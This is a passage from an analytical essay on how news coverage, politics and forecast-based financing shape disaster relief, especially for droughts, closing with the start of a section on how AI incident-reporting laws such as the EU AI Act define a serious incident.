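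Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether this pair of storms was typical. They took 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002 from EM-DAT and checked which ones the main US networks had covered and which had received help from the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, then the US government's first responder abroad. The networks covered about one disaster in ten, and the office helped in about one in five.

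Disasters covered in the news were 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief, but this doesn't show that coverage caused the relief, because severe disasters attract both reporters and aid. Adjusting for the numbers of people killed and affected cuts the gap to between 13 and 16 points, but those numbers don't fully measure how badly the survivors are doing. Officials may also alert reporters to disasters they already plan to provide relief for.

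Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked for influences on coverage that were unrelated to need. One was the Olympic Games, whose dates don't affect how many people a flood kills in another country. The other was the number of minutes the networks gave to their top three items each day, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. On the day of the 1995 verdict in the O.J. Simpson murder trial, those items took up an average of 16.5 minutes of a half-hour programme, which left little time for a foreign flood.

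| Other news at the time | Change in chance of coverage | Change in chance of US relief |
|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | −5 points | −6 points |
| 2.4 more minutes on the top three items | −4 points | −3 points |

If other news affects relief only by pushing disasters off the air, the effect of coverage is the change in relief divided by the change in coverage. For the top-three measure, this is about 0.74, so coverage raises the chance of relief by 74 percentage points. For the Olympics it is 1.1, which is impossible for a probability and shows how imprecise these estimates are. Using both measures and adjusting for severity, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated 68 points, with a standard error of about 25, so the 95% interval runs from about 18 points to the maximum of 100.

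This large effect is limited to disasters that make the news only when little else is happening. A catastrophe like the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake would get relief whatever else was in the news, and many small disasters would get none. They thought the average effect across all disasters was unlikely to exceed 16 points.

The main objection is that big news might distract officials as well as reporters. An ambassador may have less time for a flood during a political crisis, for example. Eisensee and Strömberg repeated their analysis without the four most politically charged Olympics and, separately, without the third of each year's disasters that coincided with the most other news. The estimates changed little, though they were much less precise in the second check. They also found no link between the amount of other news and the recorded severity of disasters. Coverage very probably affects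 relief, but the data record only whether the office helped, so they can't show whether coverage changes the amount of money.

### Deaths needed for equal coverage

Eisensee and Strömberg also estimated how many people each type of disaster must kill, for every person killed by a volcanic eruption, to have the same chance of coverage. The estimates adjust for the number of people affected, the country and the date.

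| Disaster | Share on US network news | Share receiving US relief | Deaths needed for equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 27% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 21% | 2 |
| Fire | 14% | 13% | 12 |
| Storm | 14% | 17% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 22% | 674 |
| Landslide | 7% | 6% | 882 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 12% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 30% | 2,395 |
| Cold wave | 6% | 1% | 3,150 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 13% | 38,920 |

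The paper's introduction gives a figure of 40,000 deaths for droughts, but the table gives that figure for food shortages. The table's figure for droughts is 2,395, still more than 1,000 times the figure for earthquakes.

These ratios are so large because deaths have only a modest effect on coverage. The table implies that ten times as many deaths add about 14 percentage points to the chance of making the news. A volcano has a 47-point advantage over a drought with the same toll, so the drought needs more than 1,000 times as many deaths to have the same chance of coverage. Small errors in the estimates therefore produce large errors in the ratios, which makes the ranking of hazards more reliable than the ratios themselves. If the estimate for droughts is off by one standard error, the ratio could be about 740 or about 7,500. For food shortages, of which there were only 38, it could be 7,500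 or 205,000.

News coverage also doesn't divide neatly between fast and slow hazards. Cold waves arrive quickly but get less coverage than droughts, and coverage of floods is closer to that of epidemics than to that of earthquakes. According to the University of Warwick, a recent study by the economist Thiemo Fetzer and colleagues found that news articles about a country rose 7.4% after an earthquake but did not rise systematically after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures.

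### Do droughts lose relief because of the news?

Eisensee and Strömberg conclude that the media bring extra relief to victims of volcanoes and earthquakes at the expense of victims of epidemics, droughts, cold waves and food shortages. They quote Andrew Natsios, who later ran the US Agency for International Development, saying that wars and famines offer "fewer spectacular events to report on". Their conclusion is a reasonable inference from two findings, that coverage raises the chance of relief and that droughts get little coverage. But their natural experiment tested only the first finding, mostly on hazards other than drought.

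Droughts made up 326 of the 5,212 disasters, about 6%. When Eisensee and Strömberg kept only types with a clear start, such as earthquakes, floods and storms, the estimated effect of coverage hardly changed. This check supports the result for sudden disasters but gives no separate estimate for slow ones. They had also dropped 408 disasters for which EM-DAT gave only the year, and many of those were probably droughts.

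Their definition of coverage also suits sudden disasters. A disaster counted as covered only if a story about it aired between two days before its recorded date and 40 days after. A drought that first made the evening news in its fifth month would count as uncovered, so the table's 4% coverage rate for droughts is probably too low. EM-DAT misses most drought deaths, which creates an error in the other direction. If the real tolls were higher than the recorded ones, a drought would need even more deaths than the table suggests to get as much coverage as a volcano.

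The relief figures don't show a disadvantage for droughts either. The US provided relief for 30% of droughts and 21% of earthquakes. Droughts also affected far more people, an average of 5.7 million each compared with 173,000 for earthquakes. The office responded to the number of people affected much more than the networks did, which makes relief more likely for hazards like drought that ruin millions of livelihoods but have few recorded deaths.

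If the networks had covered droughts as often as earthquakes, 29 more droughts in every 100 would have made the news. By a rough calculation, at most about five of those 29 would have gained relief as a result, using the average effect of 16 percentage points, or about 20 using the 68 points estimated for borderline disasters. The lower figure seems more plausible for a typical drought, but nobody has measured the effect for droughts separately.

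The economist Amartya Sen argued that the media direct government relief towards famines and away from endemic hunger because famines are more dramatic. Eisensee and Strömberg, however, found food shortages to be the least newsworthy natural disasters. Both can be true, since a famine may be less newsworthy than an earthquake but more newsworthy than chronic malnutrition in the Sahel.

### Later evidence on coverage and aid

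Later research suggests that news coverage influences only part of the aid budget. Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright interviewed 30 senior officials in 16 donor countries, according to City, University of London's *16-country study shows how news shapes governments' humanitarian aid* (2021). These countries provided more than 90% of humanitarian funding. The officials said intense national coverage led the public, campaigners and elected politicians to press for more money, whether or not the crisis merited it. But the coverage affected only small reserves kept for sudden crises. It did not affect governments' much larger annual allocations, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study shows how news shapes humanitarian aid*.

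Interviews can't measure how much money moved, and officials may prefer to describe their main budgets as unaffected by news coverage. But if they are right, publicity should matter less for a long drought, which is more likely to depend on annual allocations, than for an earthquake.

Wide differences in funding between crises are often taken as evidence of media influence, though they could also reflect donors' strategic interests. *How news coverage influences countries' emergency aid budgets* (City St George's, 2021) contrasts UN appeals for Iraq, which received 92% of their target, with those for South Sudan, which received 10%. In *The Humanitarian Crisis Coverage Report*, Dragomir and Marks (2025) analysed 78,667 articles on ten crises and found coverage very uneven. Gaza averaged 58.5 articles a day and Ukraine 19.4, according to the report's publisher, the Media and Journalism Research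 Center. Both crises are wars, so the comparison can't separate the effect of slow onset from that of politics, and it doesn't test whether coverage changed funding.

Media can also help drought victims. In Brazil, a town can get federal drought relief only if the federal government declares an emergency there, and officials have a lot of discretion. *The role of media networks in compensating political biases* (Larreguy and Monteiro, 2013) compares towns with similarly low rainfall, using close local elections to separate the effect of politics from other differences. Towns run by parties not aligned with the federal government were less likely to get a declaration. Radio stations connected to a regional network offset this bias, probably because they carried news of the drought to voters elsewhere, who could punish the federal government for ignoring it. Purely local stations and television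 did not offset it. About 12% of Brazil's commercial radio stations belonged to such a network.

Larreguy and Monteiro also cite an earlier study by Besley and Burgess, which found that Indian state governments distributed more food after poor harvests in states where more people read newspapers. A drought can therefore be newsworthy enough to bring relief if news outlets reach the right voters.

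### What voters reward

*Between drought and flood*, a study of public attitudes, found that people who perceived more severe drought were more supportive of government action on climate change, even at some economic cost. Perceived flooding had weaker effects and in some cases shifted people towards putting jobs first. The study relies on perceptions, and people already worried about the climate may be more likely to notice a drought.

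Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each. They analysed changes within each county, adjusting for national conditions, disaster damage and the previous vote. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or about $27,000 of relief per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the party's vote.

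Healy and Malhotra found that relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals and businesses, not when it went to local governments for work such as clearing debris. The direct payments included compensation for ranchers in counties designated for drought, so the pattern is not confined to sudden disasters. Almost no preparedness money went directly to individuals, so it is hard to say whether voters dislike preparedness or prefer direct payments. They also had no measure of news coverage, so they couldn't test whether voters ignore preparedness because reporters do.

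Their evidence is weaker than a natural experiment because presidents don't hand out relief at random. Counties that had voted more strongly for the president's party received more of it, about 1.8% more for each extra percentage point of the vote. The adjustments remove lasting differences between counties. But if officials steered money towards places already moving their way, some of the apparent reward would come from those shifts.

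*The Politics of Disaster Relief*, a review of dozens of studies, concludes that citizens tend to reward relief and punish slow responses regardless of how much a government has prepared. Elia, Sundstrom and Dawson (2025) studied drought in South Africa using data on real droughts, disaster declarations and elections, and an experiment with hypothetical politicians. They found that voters rewarded women in office more than men for securing drought relief, and punished women more for failing to secure it.

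Interest in preparedness can rise after a disaster, but it fades quickly. In late 2006, about a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters ranked hurricane protection as their top concern. Some of the fall is due to the different questions, but it looks much like the neglect that follows drought in Wilhite's hydro-illogical cycle, even though Katrina was a sudden disaster.

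News coverage may give local governments a reason to prepare for disasters even if voters give them none. *Does Media Coverage Affect Governments' Preparation for Natural Disasters?* (Magontier, 2020) studies US areas hit by storms. Local governments started more projects to reduce future damage where newspapers covered the storm more because more of their readers had been in its path. A one-standard-deviation rise in coverage increased the number of projects by 54%. Magontier suggests that officials avoid building a floodwall when property buyers don't know about the flood risk, because the wall would reveal it, and that this reason disappears once newspapers have reported the risk.

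### The $15 estimate

Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. They first compared disaster damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles, and found that 1% more spending went with 0.105% less damage. Then they converted these percentages into dollars:

- Average damage per election cycle: $47.0 billion, of which 0.105% is $49.4 million
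- Average preparedness spending over two cycles: $670 million, of which 1% is $6.7 million
- Damage prevented per dollar in one cycle: $49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million = $7.37

Levees and other works last longer than one cycle, so the estimate includes later benefits. It assumes that the works depreciate by 6% a year and that money could earn 4% a year elsewhere, which makes each cycle's benefit worth about two-thirds of the previous one. The benefits are about $5.00, $3.39 and $2.30 in the first three cycles and total about $15 over all cycles.

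The estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval around 0.105% runs from about 0.02% to 0.19%, which on the same assumptions gives between $3 and $27 of damage prevented per dollar spent. The estimate is also an average for past projects. If governments build the most useful levees first, the next dollar will prevent less damage than the last one, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge.

Timing could also bias the result. Governments often spend on preparedness after a disaster, and damage would usually fall after an unusually bad period even without that spending. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for earlier damage, which reduced the estimated effect by about a fifth, but the adjustment may not remove all of the bias.

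Their conversion to dollars probably exaggerates the return. It applies the 0.105% reduction to damage in every county, but in about two-thirds of their county records the federal government had spent nothing on preparedness in the three years before the election, so a 1% increase would add no money. It also leaves out the state and local money that often accompanies federal grants. In the other direction, it counts only damage to property and crops, so it gives no value to lives saved.

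Other estimates are lower. FEMA quotes $6 saved per dollar spent, which Magontier traces to a review of 23 years of federal grants that did count deaths and injuries. James Lee Witt's earlier figure, cited by Wilhite, was $2. All three estimates support spending more on preparedness, but Healy and Malhotra's is no better a guide to drought than Witt's, because the programmes they studied paid for such things as flood control, firefighter training and beach erosion works, and none was specifically for drought.

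### Governments that don't ask for drought aid

Relief for a foreign disaster also depends on whether the affected government wants it. In 1985 Sudan had a famine about as large as Ethiopia's, but its government presented conditions as normal because it feared that an emergency would expose the failure of its farm policy. It asked for aid only when it could no longer deny the famine.

Grossman (2024), in *No relief*, argues that governments are more often reluctant to request emergency aid in slow disasters. Donors see an earthquake or flood as beyond a government's control, so asking for help looks competent. A drought gives months of warning, so asking for help suggests that the government wasted them. Leaders who want long-term development aid, much of which passes through their own ministries, may therefore give up emergency aid to protect their reputation with donors. The current draft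 of this working paper dates from February 2024, and no journal appears to have published it.

Grossman compared floods and droughts in lower-income countries from 1989 to 2019, using EM-DAT records of disasters that affected at least 1% of the population. Grossman then used news reports and documents from governments and aid agencies to determine whether each government had declared an emergency or requested foreign aid. The abstract gives 546 disasters, but the main analysis uses 564 (319 floods and 245 droughts).

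| Government response | Floods | Droughts | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared an emergency | 35% | 28% | 14 points |
| Requested foreign aid | 28% | 25% | 15 points |

The unadjusted gap in aid requests is only three points. It grows to 12 when Grossman compares disasters within the same country and accounts for differences between years, probably because drought-prone countries request aid more often in general. It grows to 15 after adjusting for other differences, including the share of people affected. Droughts affected 16% of the population on average and floods 5%, so droughts should lead to more requests if nothing else differed.

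The evidence for reputation as the cause is thinner. In a survey of officials in Niger, 80% wanted donors to increase development aid rather than humanitarian aid, and most thought the country's image abroad was very important. The survey shows that officials have the motive Grossman describes, but not that it stopped them from asking for drought aid. Grossman also looked at ratings of countries' political and economic risk. After a government both declared an emergency and requested aid for a drought, its economic rating fell by almost seven points on a 100-point scale, and there was no similar fall after floods. But requests alone had no significant effect on either rating, although the theory implies they should.

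A government might also request aid less often during a drought because it can't tell when the emergency has begun, or because it expects donors to refuse. Grossman's data give some support to the second explanation. When governments had responded in the same way, the United States was still about 22 percentage points more likely to offer aid for a flood than for a drought of similar size. That fits the idea that droughts suffer from poor publicity, although Grossman didn't measure coverage. The records may also miss late requests, because they allow a delay of at most a year and a drought can last several years.

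Countries with public drought monitoring could help separate these explanations. Kenya's monthly bulletins, for example, make it hard for the government to say that it didn't know. If governments with such bulletins still asked for help later in droughts than in floods, uncertainty about when a drought began would be a less likely reason, and fear for their reputation or doubts about donors more likely.

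## Trials and evaluations of aid released on a forecast

Agreeing in advance when drought aid will be released can get around governments' reluctance to request it, because nobody has to ask during the crisis.

The 2011 famine in Somalia shows why aid agencies began to try releasing aid on a forecast. Forecasters warned from the second half of 2010 that the rains would probably fail, and analysts repeated the warning in spring 2011 as crops failed and food prices rose. Donors gave most of the extra money only after 20 July 2011, when the UN declared a famine in parts of the south. About 258,000 more people than expected died between October 2010 and April 2012, about half of them children under five.

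War explains part of the delay. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had expelled many aid agencies, and other agencies feared prosecution under US counter-terrorism law if their aid reached the group. But nobody was obliged to act on the warnings either. *The Long Road to Acting Ahead* (Jaime, Tozier de la Poterie and colleagues, 2026) traces the same failure through several decades of disasters and attributes it to gaps in communication, local capacity, financing and political will. Anticipatory action, which is aid agreed in advance and released on a forecast, mainly addresses the financing and would not have got food past al-Shabaab.

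### How a forecast releases money

The Red Cross and other agencies call aid released on a forecast "forecast-based financing" or "anticipatory action". The first two pilots, in Togo and Uganda in 2015, were for floods, according to *An approach that works* (2025), a briefing from Anticipation Hub, a network of agencies that use the approach.

Pople and Coll-Black (2024) write in *Adaptive Social Protection to Support Poor and Vulnerable People*, a World Bank case study, that agencies have to arrange a sum of money, a trigger for releasing it, and a plan for who gets what in advance. In July 2020 the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) used a two-stage trigger on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. A forecast of high water ten days ahead started the preparations. A later forecast released 4,500 taka, about two weeks' food spending, to each of more than 23,000 very poor households five days before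 the flood peaked. Previous flood aid had arrived 100 days later than that.

Some early aid programmes wait until instruments show that the shock has happened, instead of acting on a forecast, and then pay faster than usual. Pople and Coll-Black call this early response. The distinction matters for drought, where forecasts are weakest.

### When it pays to act

Under the cost-loss rule, an agency should act on a forecast when the probability of the hazard times the loss avoided exceeds the cost of acting. The threshold probability is therefore the cost divided by the loss avoided. If $50 of fodder would save a herding family $200 worth of animals in a drought and nothing otherwise, the agency should provide it when the forecast probability of drought is above 25%.

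The rule explains why plans often have a readiness stage. If an agency spends $5 a family on the lists and contracts needed for a later payment, and makes that payment only once the shock is nearly certain, the preparation makes possible a net gain of $150 a family. Readiness is therefore worth paying for when the probability of the shock is above about 3%.

The threshold also depends on how much a false alarm wastes. If the fodder is worth $30 to a family even in a normal year, acting is worthwhile when p × $200 + (1 − p) × $30 exceeds $50, which lowers the threshold to about 12%. A fixed budget raises the threshold again, because money spent on a false alarm is not available when a drought comes.

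Here is how three triggers might perform over 20 seasons, in a place that has five shocks in that time. The numbers are invented.

| Trigger | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of payments made in a shock year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood forecast, five days ahead | 4 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Drought forecast, three months before the rains are due | 3 | 2 | 5 | 38% |
| Rainfall measured at harvest | 5 | 0 | 1 | 83% |

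Suppose again that $50 of aid saves a family $200 if the hazard strikes and nothing in a false alarm. Over the 20 seasons, acting on the flood forecast gains each family 4 × $200 − 5 × $50 = $550, and acting on the drought forecast gains 3 × $200 − 8 × $50 = $200. Measuring the rain at harvest is far more accurate than forecasting the drought, but by then fodder is expensive and the weakest animals have died. If $50 then saves only $100, the gain is 5 × $100 − 6 × $50 = $200, the same as from the drought forecast.

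A drought planner who acts earlier must therefore accept more false alarms. Flood planners face the same trade-off over days instead of months, and a five-day forecast is usually much better than a seasonal one.

### Calibrating a drought trigger in Madagascar

Madagascar's government, its weather service and UN agencies have built a drought trigger for the Grand Sud, the dry south of the island. PreventionWeb's *Anticipatory action for drought in Southern Madagascar* describes the version they introduced in 2022–23. That version uses seasonal forecasts, including signs of El Niño, the Pacific warming that often brings drought to southern Africa. It also uses observed rainfall, soil moisture, vegetation, food prices, local stocks and household diets.

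Food security specialists set a threshold for each indicator by comparing past readings with past crop shortfalls, livestock condition and hunger. They chose the levels at which people had suffered losses, which may differ from the levels at which the weather was unusual. The indicators feed into one score for each district. The protocol has three stages (monitoring, alert and anticipatory action), and a district reaches the last when its score is 55% or more.

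In a hypothetical calibration, a district's score passed 55% in six of the past 20 seasons, and crops failed in five of those six. Lowering the threshold to 45% might catch one more crop failure but add four false alarms. The cost-loss rule determines whether that is worthwhile. Because there are so few droughts to calibrate against, one unusual season can move the threshold. Records of drought losses are also often poor. Including prices and diets ties the score more closely to harm but may delay the trigger, since both tend to worsen only after a drought has begun to hurt people.

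In July 2023, forecasts of poor rain for the season starting that October met the trigger for aid in three districts of Madagascar: Betroka, Betioky and Tsihombe. Agencies sent warnings, cash and drought-tolerant seed from late 2023 to mid-2024. WFP acted on the same round of El Niño forecasts in Lesotho, Mozambique and Zimbabwe, according to its *Anticipating the Impact of Drought in Madagascar* (2025).

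### Basis risk in Malawi

A calibrated trigger can still miss a disaster. Malawi bought drought insurance for the 2015–16 season from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency whose policies pay when a model that uses satellite rainfall data estimates that enough people will be affected. The harvest was so poor that the president declared a state of disaster in April 2016, and about 6.5 million people needed food aid. The model estimated that about 21,000 people were affected, so the policy paid nothing.

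The insurance model assumed that farmers in Malawi had planted slow-ripening maize, but a review found that many had planted faster varieties, which need rain at different times. After correcting this, the insurer paid about $8 million, which arrived early in 2017, when people had been short of food for months. This was a damaging form of basis risk. The index measured the rain reasonably well but represented the harvest badly, and the error did not show until the crop failed.

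### Flood trials

The best evidence on early aid comes from studies of floods. WFP (2025) reviewed 16 studies of its own programmes, half on drought and half on floods or cyclones, and graded them by how well they ruled out other explanations. Only two, both on floods, received the top grade, because they randomly assigned people to early or later aid.

Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Action for Floods*, report those two trials, in 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh. The first survey round covered 2,212 households in Nepal and 4,721 in Bangladesh. Within each trial, villages had the same warning, flood and one-off payment ($115 in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh) and differed only in when they were paid. In Bangladesh, the early villages got the money two days before the flood peak and the later ones about a month after it. In Nepal, the early money began to arrive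 two days after the peak and the rest about six weeks after it, so that trial tested fast relief, not aid ahead of a flood.

Food security was measured in two ways. The food consumption score adds up how often a household eats each type of food, weighted by nutritional value. It averaged about 47 in the later group. The coping index counts how often people resort to measures such as skipping meals, so a lower number is better.

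| Survey | Who had been paid | Early group's food score compared with the later group's | Early group's coping index compared with the later group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, within about a month | Early group only | 1.1 higher | 1.1 lower |
| Second, weeks after the later payment | Both | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Third, three to eight months after the peak | Both | No significant difference | 0.9 lower (Bangladesh only) |

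The early gain in food was small, at 2.4%, and came mostly from Nepal. Early cash also raised life satisfaction by 0.18 standard deviations and lowered a measure of anxiety and depression by 0.10. In Bangladesh, households that had received early cash borrowed 17% less than those still waiting for theirs.

Christian and colleagues call this a pure gain, since early recipients were better off for some weeks and no worse off later. Results from a third group in Bangladesh, which waited two months for its money, support this view. Just after the second group was paid, the early group still scored 2.25 points higher on food than the third group, which had received nothing yet, so the benefit of early payment had not yet worn off.

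In *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?*, a synthesis for the aid organisation Mercy Corps, Humphrey and Kurtz (2026) interpret the same results more cautiously. They argue that the two groups converged so quickly that the total gain may be "modest at best". Both interpretations fit the data, because eating better for a month after a flood benefits a family but does not leave it richer.

In both trials, the researchers chose the recipients in advance, then the trigger fired and a severe flood followed. The trials therefore estimate the benefit of sending money early when the forecast is right, but not how often it is right or what a false alarm costs.

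Evaluations find larger effects when the comparison group received no aid. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The importance of being early?*, studied the 2020 payments on the Jamuna and found that recipients lost fewer assets and were better off both during the flood and three months later. Pople and Coll-Black put the gain in life satisfaction at 18.7%. The comparison households missed the payment because they lacked the right kind of mobile money account, and they may have differed from recipients in other ways.

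Humphrey and Kurtz think early aid can have benefits beyond arriving sooner when a shock threatens people's livelihoods and the payment is large. Their main flood example is a randomised trial in north-eastern Nigeria, where the International Rescue Committee gave 725 households about $400 each before a flood and gave another 725 the same amount after it. Early recipients ate no better than later ones, but more of them took precautions, such as reinforcing their shelters. In Mongolia, $236 given before an extreme winter helped poorer herders avoid large losses of livestock.

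The argument is plausible, but nobody has yet measured whether these households were better off years later. Pople and Coll-Black, summarising the trials in Nigeria and Nepal, report limited long-term effects on assets. Reinforcing a shelter is a reasonable sign of protection, but it does not show that the house survived.

### Drought trials and comparisons

There is less evidence on drought. The main randomised test of timing comes from Niger, where the government used a satellite index of whether crops had received enough water. According to the World Bank's *Tackling food insecurity with satellites and cash*, the trigger was a fall in the index to 10% below its long-term median at the end of the growing season. Because the trigger was a measurement rather than a forecast, the programme counts as early response. The index reached the trigger in November 2021, and 15,400 households received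 monthly payments from March 2022.

*The Earlier the Better?* (Pople, Premand and colleagues, 2025) compared three schedules: four large payments before the lean season (the hungry months before the next harvest), four large ones during it (the usual practice), and 12 smaller ones through the year. Pople and Coll-Black report that, before the lean season, households paid early had 8% higher food security, 17.6% higher consumption and 17.8% higher psychological well-being than those on the usual schedule. The early group remained better off during the lean season, while the usual-schedule group was receiving its payments. Afterwards the differences disappeared, and Pople and colleagues found no clear effect on livelihoods.

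The gains are larger than in the flood trials, and they lasted into the months when the others were being paid. They might have been larger still, but despite a good trigger, the money came about three months late because the government had not arranged in advance how to enrol people or pay them.

An earlier study in Niger, with less encouraging results, tested whether starting lean-season cash transfers two months earlier would reduce acute malnutrition among young children. Concern Worldwide's *Evidence from a cash transfer project in Niger* reports a temporary improvement in food security but no evidence that the earlier start prevented malnutrition. Cash does not treat the infections that often cause children to lose weight.

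Payment size may matter as much as timing. Humphrey and Kurtz report that FAO randomly assigned households in Somalia to receive either $210 at once or $70 a month for three months ahead of a forecast drought. Both improved food security, but only the lump sum clearly reduced livestock losses in the short term, perhaps because a herder can't buy a season's fodder with $70.

None of the eight drought studies in WFP's review was randomised. In most of them, households that received early aid generally ate better than those that didn't. Recipients in Lesotho were 5% more likely to have an acceptable diet, though the difference was not statistically significant. Those in Niger were 7.7% more likely, but the sample was only 203. In Zimbabwe, recipients had a worse diet than the comparison group even though they harvested more grain (27.6 kg per hectare against 4.8 kg), and WFP could not explain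 the contradiction.

In a 2024 study of Madagascar, aid recipients in the Grand Sud scored about three points (12%) higher on food than the comparison group, and 78% of them planted crops, compared with 60% of the comparison group. WFP gave the study its lowest grade because the analysis did not adjust for differences between the groups, such as the fact that far fewer of the comparison households owned livestock to begin with.

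Humphrey and Kurtz suggest that early aid may protect people less in a drought because they find it harder to choose how to act. Before a flood, a family knows what to do and roughly how long it has. In the 2021 drought in Somalia, herders who sold animals early risked a loss if the rain came, and those who moved their herds risked meeting armed groups. Many knew the forecast and still waited. Cash would have helped them buy food but would not have made the decision easier.

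### Does early aid cost less?

The most careful estimate for drought comes from *Cost-Effectiveness of Anticipatory Action* (de Brauw, 2025), which compares WFP's early aid in three countries with the same amount given after the shock. De Brauw valued each extra point on the food score at $2 per person and, where the data allowed, estimated the income that families kept by not selling animals.

| Country | People reached | Food gains | Livestock gains | Total as a share of programme cost |
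|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesotho | 41,200 | $264,000 | $635,000 | 28% |
| Madagascar | 151,701 | $990,000 | Not estimated | 23% |
| Mozambique | 58,955 | $495,000 | $93,500 | 23% |

The Lesotho livestock estimate illustrates the method. Families without early aid were 17.5 percentage points more likely to sell animals because of the drought. De Brauw estimated that such a sale cuts income by 12.8% in the first year, and average income was about $880 a person. Multiplying these numbers gives an average first-year gain of $19.70 per livestock owner. About 31% of recipients owned livestock, so the first-year gain across the programme was about $254,000. If income recovers steadily over five years, the total gain is two and a half times that.

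De Brauw rounded several values down and left out benefits such as dignity, which lowers the estimates, but two other assumptions raise them. The $2 is a value for a full year, yet de Brauw also assumes that late aid brings the other families up to the same level once it arrives. If the gap lasted only three months, the food gains would be a quarter as large, and the totals would fall to about 22% in Lesotho, 9% in Mozambique and 6% in Madagascar.

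The other assumption is that mistargeting cost nothing. De Brauw argues that almost everyone who got aid probably needed it, because the programmes reached at most 6.6% of the people in need. But in household surveys, 27% of recipients in Mozambique had an adequate diet and no need of emergency measures, compared with 14% of the comparison group. Some of that difference may be an effect of the aid. More importantly, the droughts came in all three countries, so the assumption of zero cost was made for a case in which the forecast was right.

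The cost-loss rule gives the accuracy a forecast needs for early aid to be worthwhile. On the Lesotho figure, a dollar of early aid is worth 28 cents more than a dollar of late aid when a drought comes. When no drought comes, the late dollar is saved. If the early dollar were then wasted, the forecast would have to be right 78% of the time for early aid to break even. If families got 80 cents of value from each dollar in a normal year, it would have to be right about 42% of the time. Both figures are demanding for a seasonal forecast, so the case for early drought aid depends heavily on cash being useful to poor households in any year. It probably is, but that is also an argument for giving them cash every year.

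Other estimates are higher. FAO calculated that each dollar it spent ahead of El Niño in 2023–24 returned $1.36 to $2.98. It compared benefits and avoided losses with the cost of the aid, not with what the same money would have achieved if spent later. *Saving lives, time and money* (2025), by FAO, WFP and OCHA, gives a best-case return of $7 per dollar.

### Scale and the German evaluation

Worldwide funding agreed in advance grew from a small base of $148 million in 2023 to $248 million in 2024. According to WFP's *Anticipatory Action Year in Focus 2025* (2026), its plans covered 6.3 million people in 47 countries in 2025, but it paid out a little over $35 million ahead of disasters to help 1.2 million people, or about $29 a person. As with insurance, most people covered by a plan get nothing in a given year.

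The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) commits money to particular countries and hazards in advance, including $7.5 million for the Philippines in 2021, $6 million for cyclones in Mozambique and $4 million for Cuba. In *From Pilot to Policy*, a report for the UN's humanitarian office, Katch (2026) explains that these plans concentrate on severe shocks, so governments need other money for frequent ones. Katch also reports that since 2025, the law in the Philippines has allowed authorities to declare a state of imminent disaster and spend disaster funds before a severe storm arrives. Previously, audit rules made early spending difficult, and part of the money went unspent.

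Germany has been one of the main donors, with a target of 5% of its humanitarian budget. Its foreign ministry commissioned an evaluation from the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a Berlin think tank, which interviewed 152 experts and visited Ethiopia, Kenya and Mozambique. GPPi's *Getting Ahead of Humanitarian Crises* criticises weak links between funding for plans and funding for payouts, which can leave a country with a trigger but no money to release when it is met. The ministry also had no clear priorities among partners or regions, and it had not achieved the savings it hoped for, partly because agencies did not consistently reuse plans or make payouts large enough to spread the fixed costs.

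GPPi goes further than the trials support when it calls the evidence that early action prevents irreversible harm "unambiguous". Its evaluators relied mainly on documents, interviews and focus groups, which are useful for finding out why a plan stalled but poor for estimating what would have happened without it. Their criticisms of how the system works are therefore more persuasive than their conclusions about its effects.

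They also recommend doubling the target to 10%, because Germany is cutting its humanitarian budget and the present share would buy about half as much. Evidence may not keep up with new plans. According to the Anticipation Hub, plans in Asia and the Pacific already far outnumber studies of whether they work.

### Harm without a peak

Katch places anticipatory action in the window between a forecast and the peak of a hazard's impact. Without a peak, an agency can't tell whether its aid was early. For a flood, a river gauge gives the peak to the hour. For drought, the lean season is a rougher substitute because it comes at about the same time each year, and the phases in Kenya's drought bulletins serve a similar purpose.

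Sea-level rise has no such peak. The forecast that the sea will be higher in 30 years is more certain than any seasonal forecast of rain, so aid does not need a trigger. Because the probability is close to one, the cost-loss rule favors building a sea wall or moving a village whenever that costs less than the losses it would prevent. A government can make that comparison now, and waiting for a threshold only wastes time. The same certainty also makes the losses uninsurable.

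Forecast triggers can still help with the sudden events that gradual change makes worse. Aid released on a storm forecast could have paid to move the houses nearest the river in Newtok a few days before Typhoon Merbok, but not to build the runway, school and power plant at Mertarvik, which took years. Forecast triggers are even less useful against chronic hunger in the Sahel, which persists without drought.

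## What AI incident laws count as an incident

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) also contain triggers, but these require a report instead of releasing money. When an AI system causes certain kinds of harm, the company behind it must tell a regulator within a set time. An AI incident is an occurrence that a law or database treats as reportable, and definitions differ. Most legal definitions are event-based, although the EU's rules also cover some continuing harm, especially discrimination.

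In July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own reporting laws.

### Serious incidents in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets reporting duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that companies use to screen job applicants or score borrowers. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction involving an AI system counts as a serious incident if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

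- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

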